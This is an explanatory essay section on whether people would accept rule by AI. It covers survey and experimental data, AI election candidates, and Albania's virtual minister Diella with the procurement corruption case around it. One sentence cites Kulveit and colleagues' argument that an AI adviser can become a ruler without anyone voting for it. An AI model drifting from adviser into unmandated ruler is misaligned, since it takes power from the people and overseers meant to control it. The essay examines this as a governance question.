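Whether people would resist rule by AI depends partly on whether they would object to it. In 2021 the Center for the Governance of Change, at IE University in Spain, asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, with support at 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy. In China 75% supported it, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were opposed.

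These figures probably overstate the appeal of AI, because the question combined two proposals. Someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes. When the same centre asked in 2019 about letting an AI make important decisions on running the country, only 25% of Europeans were in favour. The samples were also small, averaging about 250 people per country, which gives each country's figure a margin of error of around six points.

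In an experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), 572 participants judged decisions in the European Union made by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. They thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but rated the combination about as highly for the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. They tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate in every respect. People seem to be much more comfortable with an AI adviser than an AI ruler, although Kulveit and colleagues would reply that an adviser can become a ruler without anyone voting for it.

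All three studies are older than ChatGPT, so the participants were judging something most had never used. Two elections provide more recent evidence. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes Andrew Gray, who stood for the British parliament in 2023 and promised to let software guide his positions. He won 99 of about 36,000 votes, or 0.3%. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, as an AI candidate and won 327 of about 11,500 votes, almost 3%. Unknown candidates without a party usually do badly, so these results are weak evidence of how voters view AI.

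### Albania's minister for artificial intelligence

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, introduced an AI minister called Diella ("sun") on September 11, 2025, four months after winning an election. Albanians didn't get to vote on the idea. Diella was to oversee all public procurement, free from bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is a serious obstacle. Rama has called Albania "a country of cousins", where complete fairness is difficult.

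A week later Diella appeared on screens in parliament as a woman in traditional dress. DW quotes the speech: "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They also boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according to Fortune (2025).

Officially, Rama is in command. Kayser-Bril quotes a decree of September 19 that makes the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry". The Lowy Institute mentions the worry that politicians will blame the bot for unpopular decisions. The decree should make this harder, though they can still try.

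Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's website for public services, and more than a year later it still was one. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that it could make decisions by itself. The avatar's face and voice belong to an actor, Anila Bisha, who was watching television with her family when Rama presented the avatar as a minister. Bisha had agreed to let the website use her face and voice for a year, and she sued the government for €1 million. The government says the claim has no basis. The project won an award for government innovation in Dubai the same month she sued.

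In December 2025 a court put senior officials of the National Agency for Information Society, which built Diella, under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, some of them in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders don't include Diella's development, and by August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone.

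A *New York Times* report republished by Alfapress raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption. Kayser-Bril thinks an AI minister could make corruption easier. Officials and companies that rig a tender have to conspire with one another, which is risky. If software nobody could audit chose the winner, someone could favour a bidder by altering the code or the training data, without leaving a trace. Fewer people would have to cooperate, so an AI meant to prevent corruption could concentrate the power to commit it. The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. This would be a good answer if the auditors were independent, but by August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

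ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the scandal overshadowed Diella's first anniversary. Rama nonetheless told the United Nations that month that he had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

The Albanian government introduced a new system of centralised procurement on November 17, 2026. The country's public broadcaster still called Diella a minister and credited it with presenting the system (Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. But the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports him as saying that technology would support each step while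 people continued to make the decisions. The agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

This falls far short of tenders that no human can corrupt, but it is probably wiser. Like Sibyl, Diella is a machine with people behind it, but Albanians know who those people are. They can prosecute the officials and vote against the prime minister, neither of which would be much use against one of Asimov's Machines.
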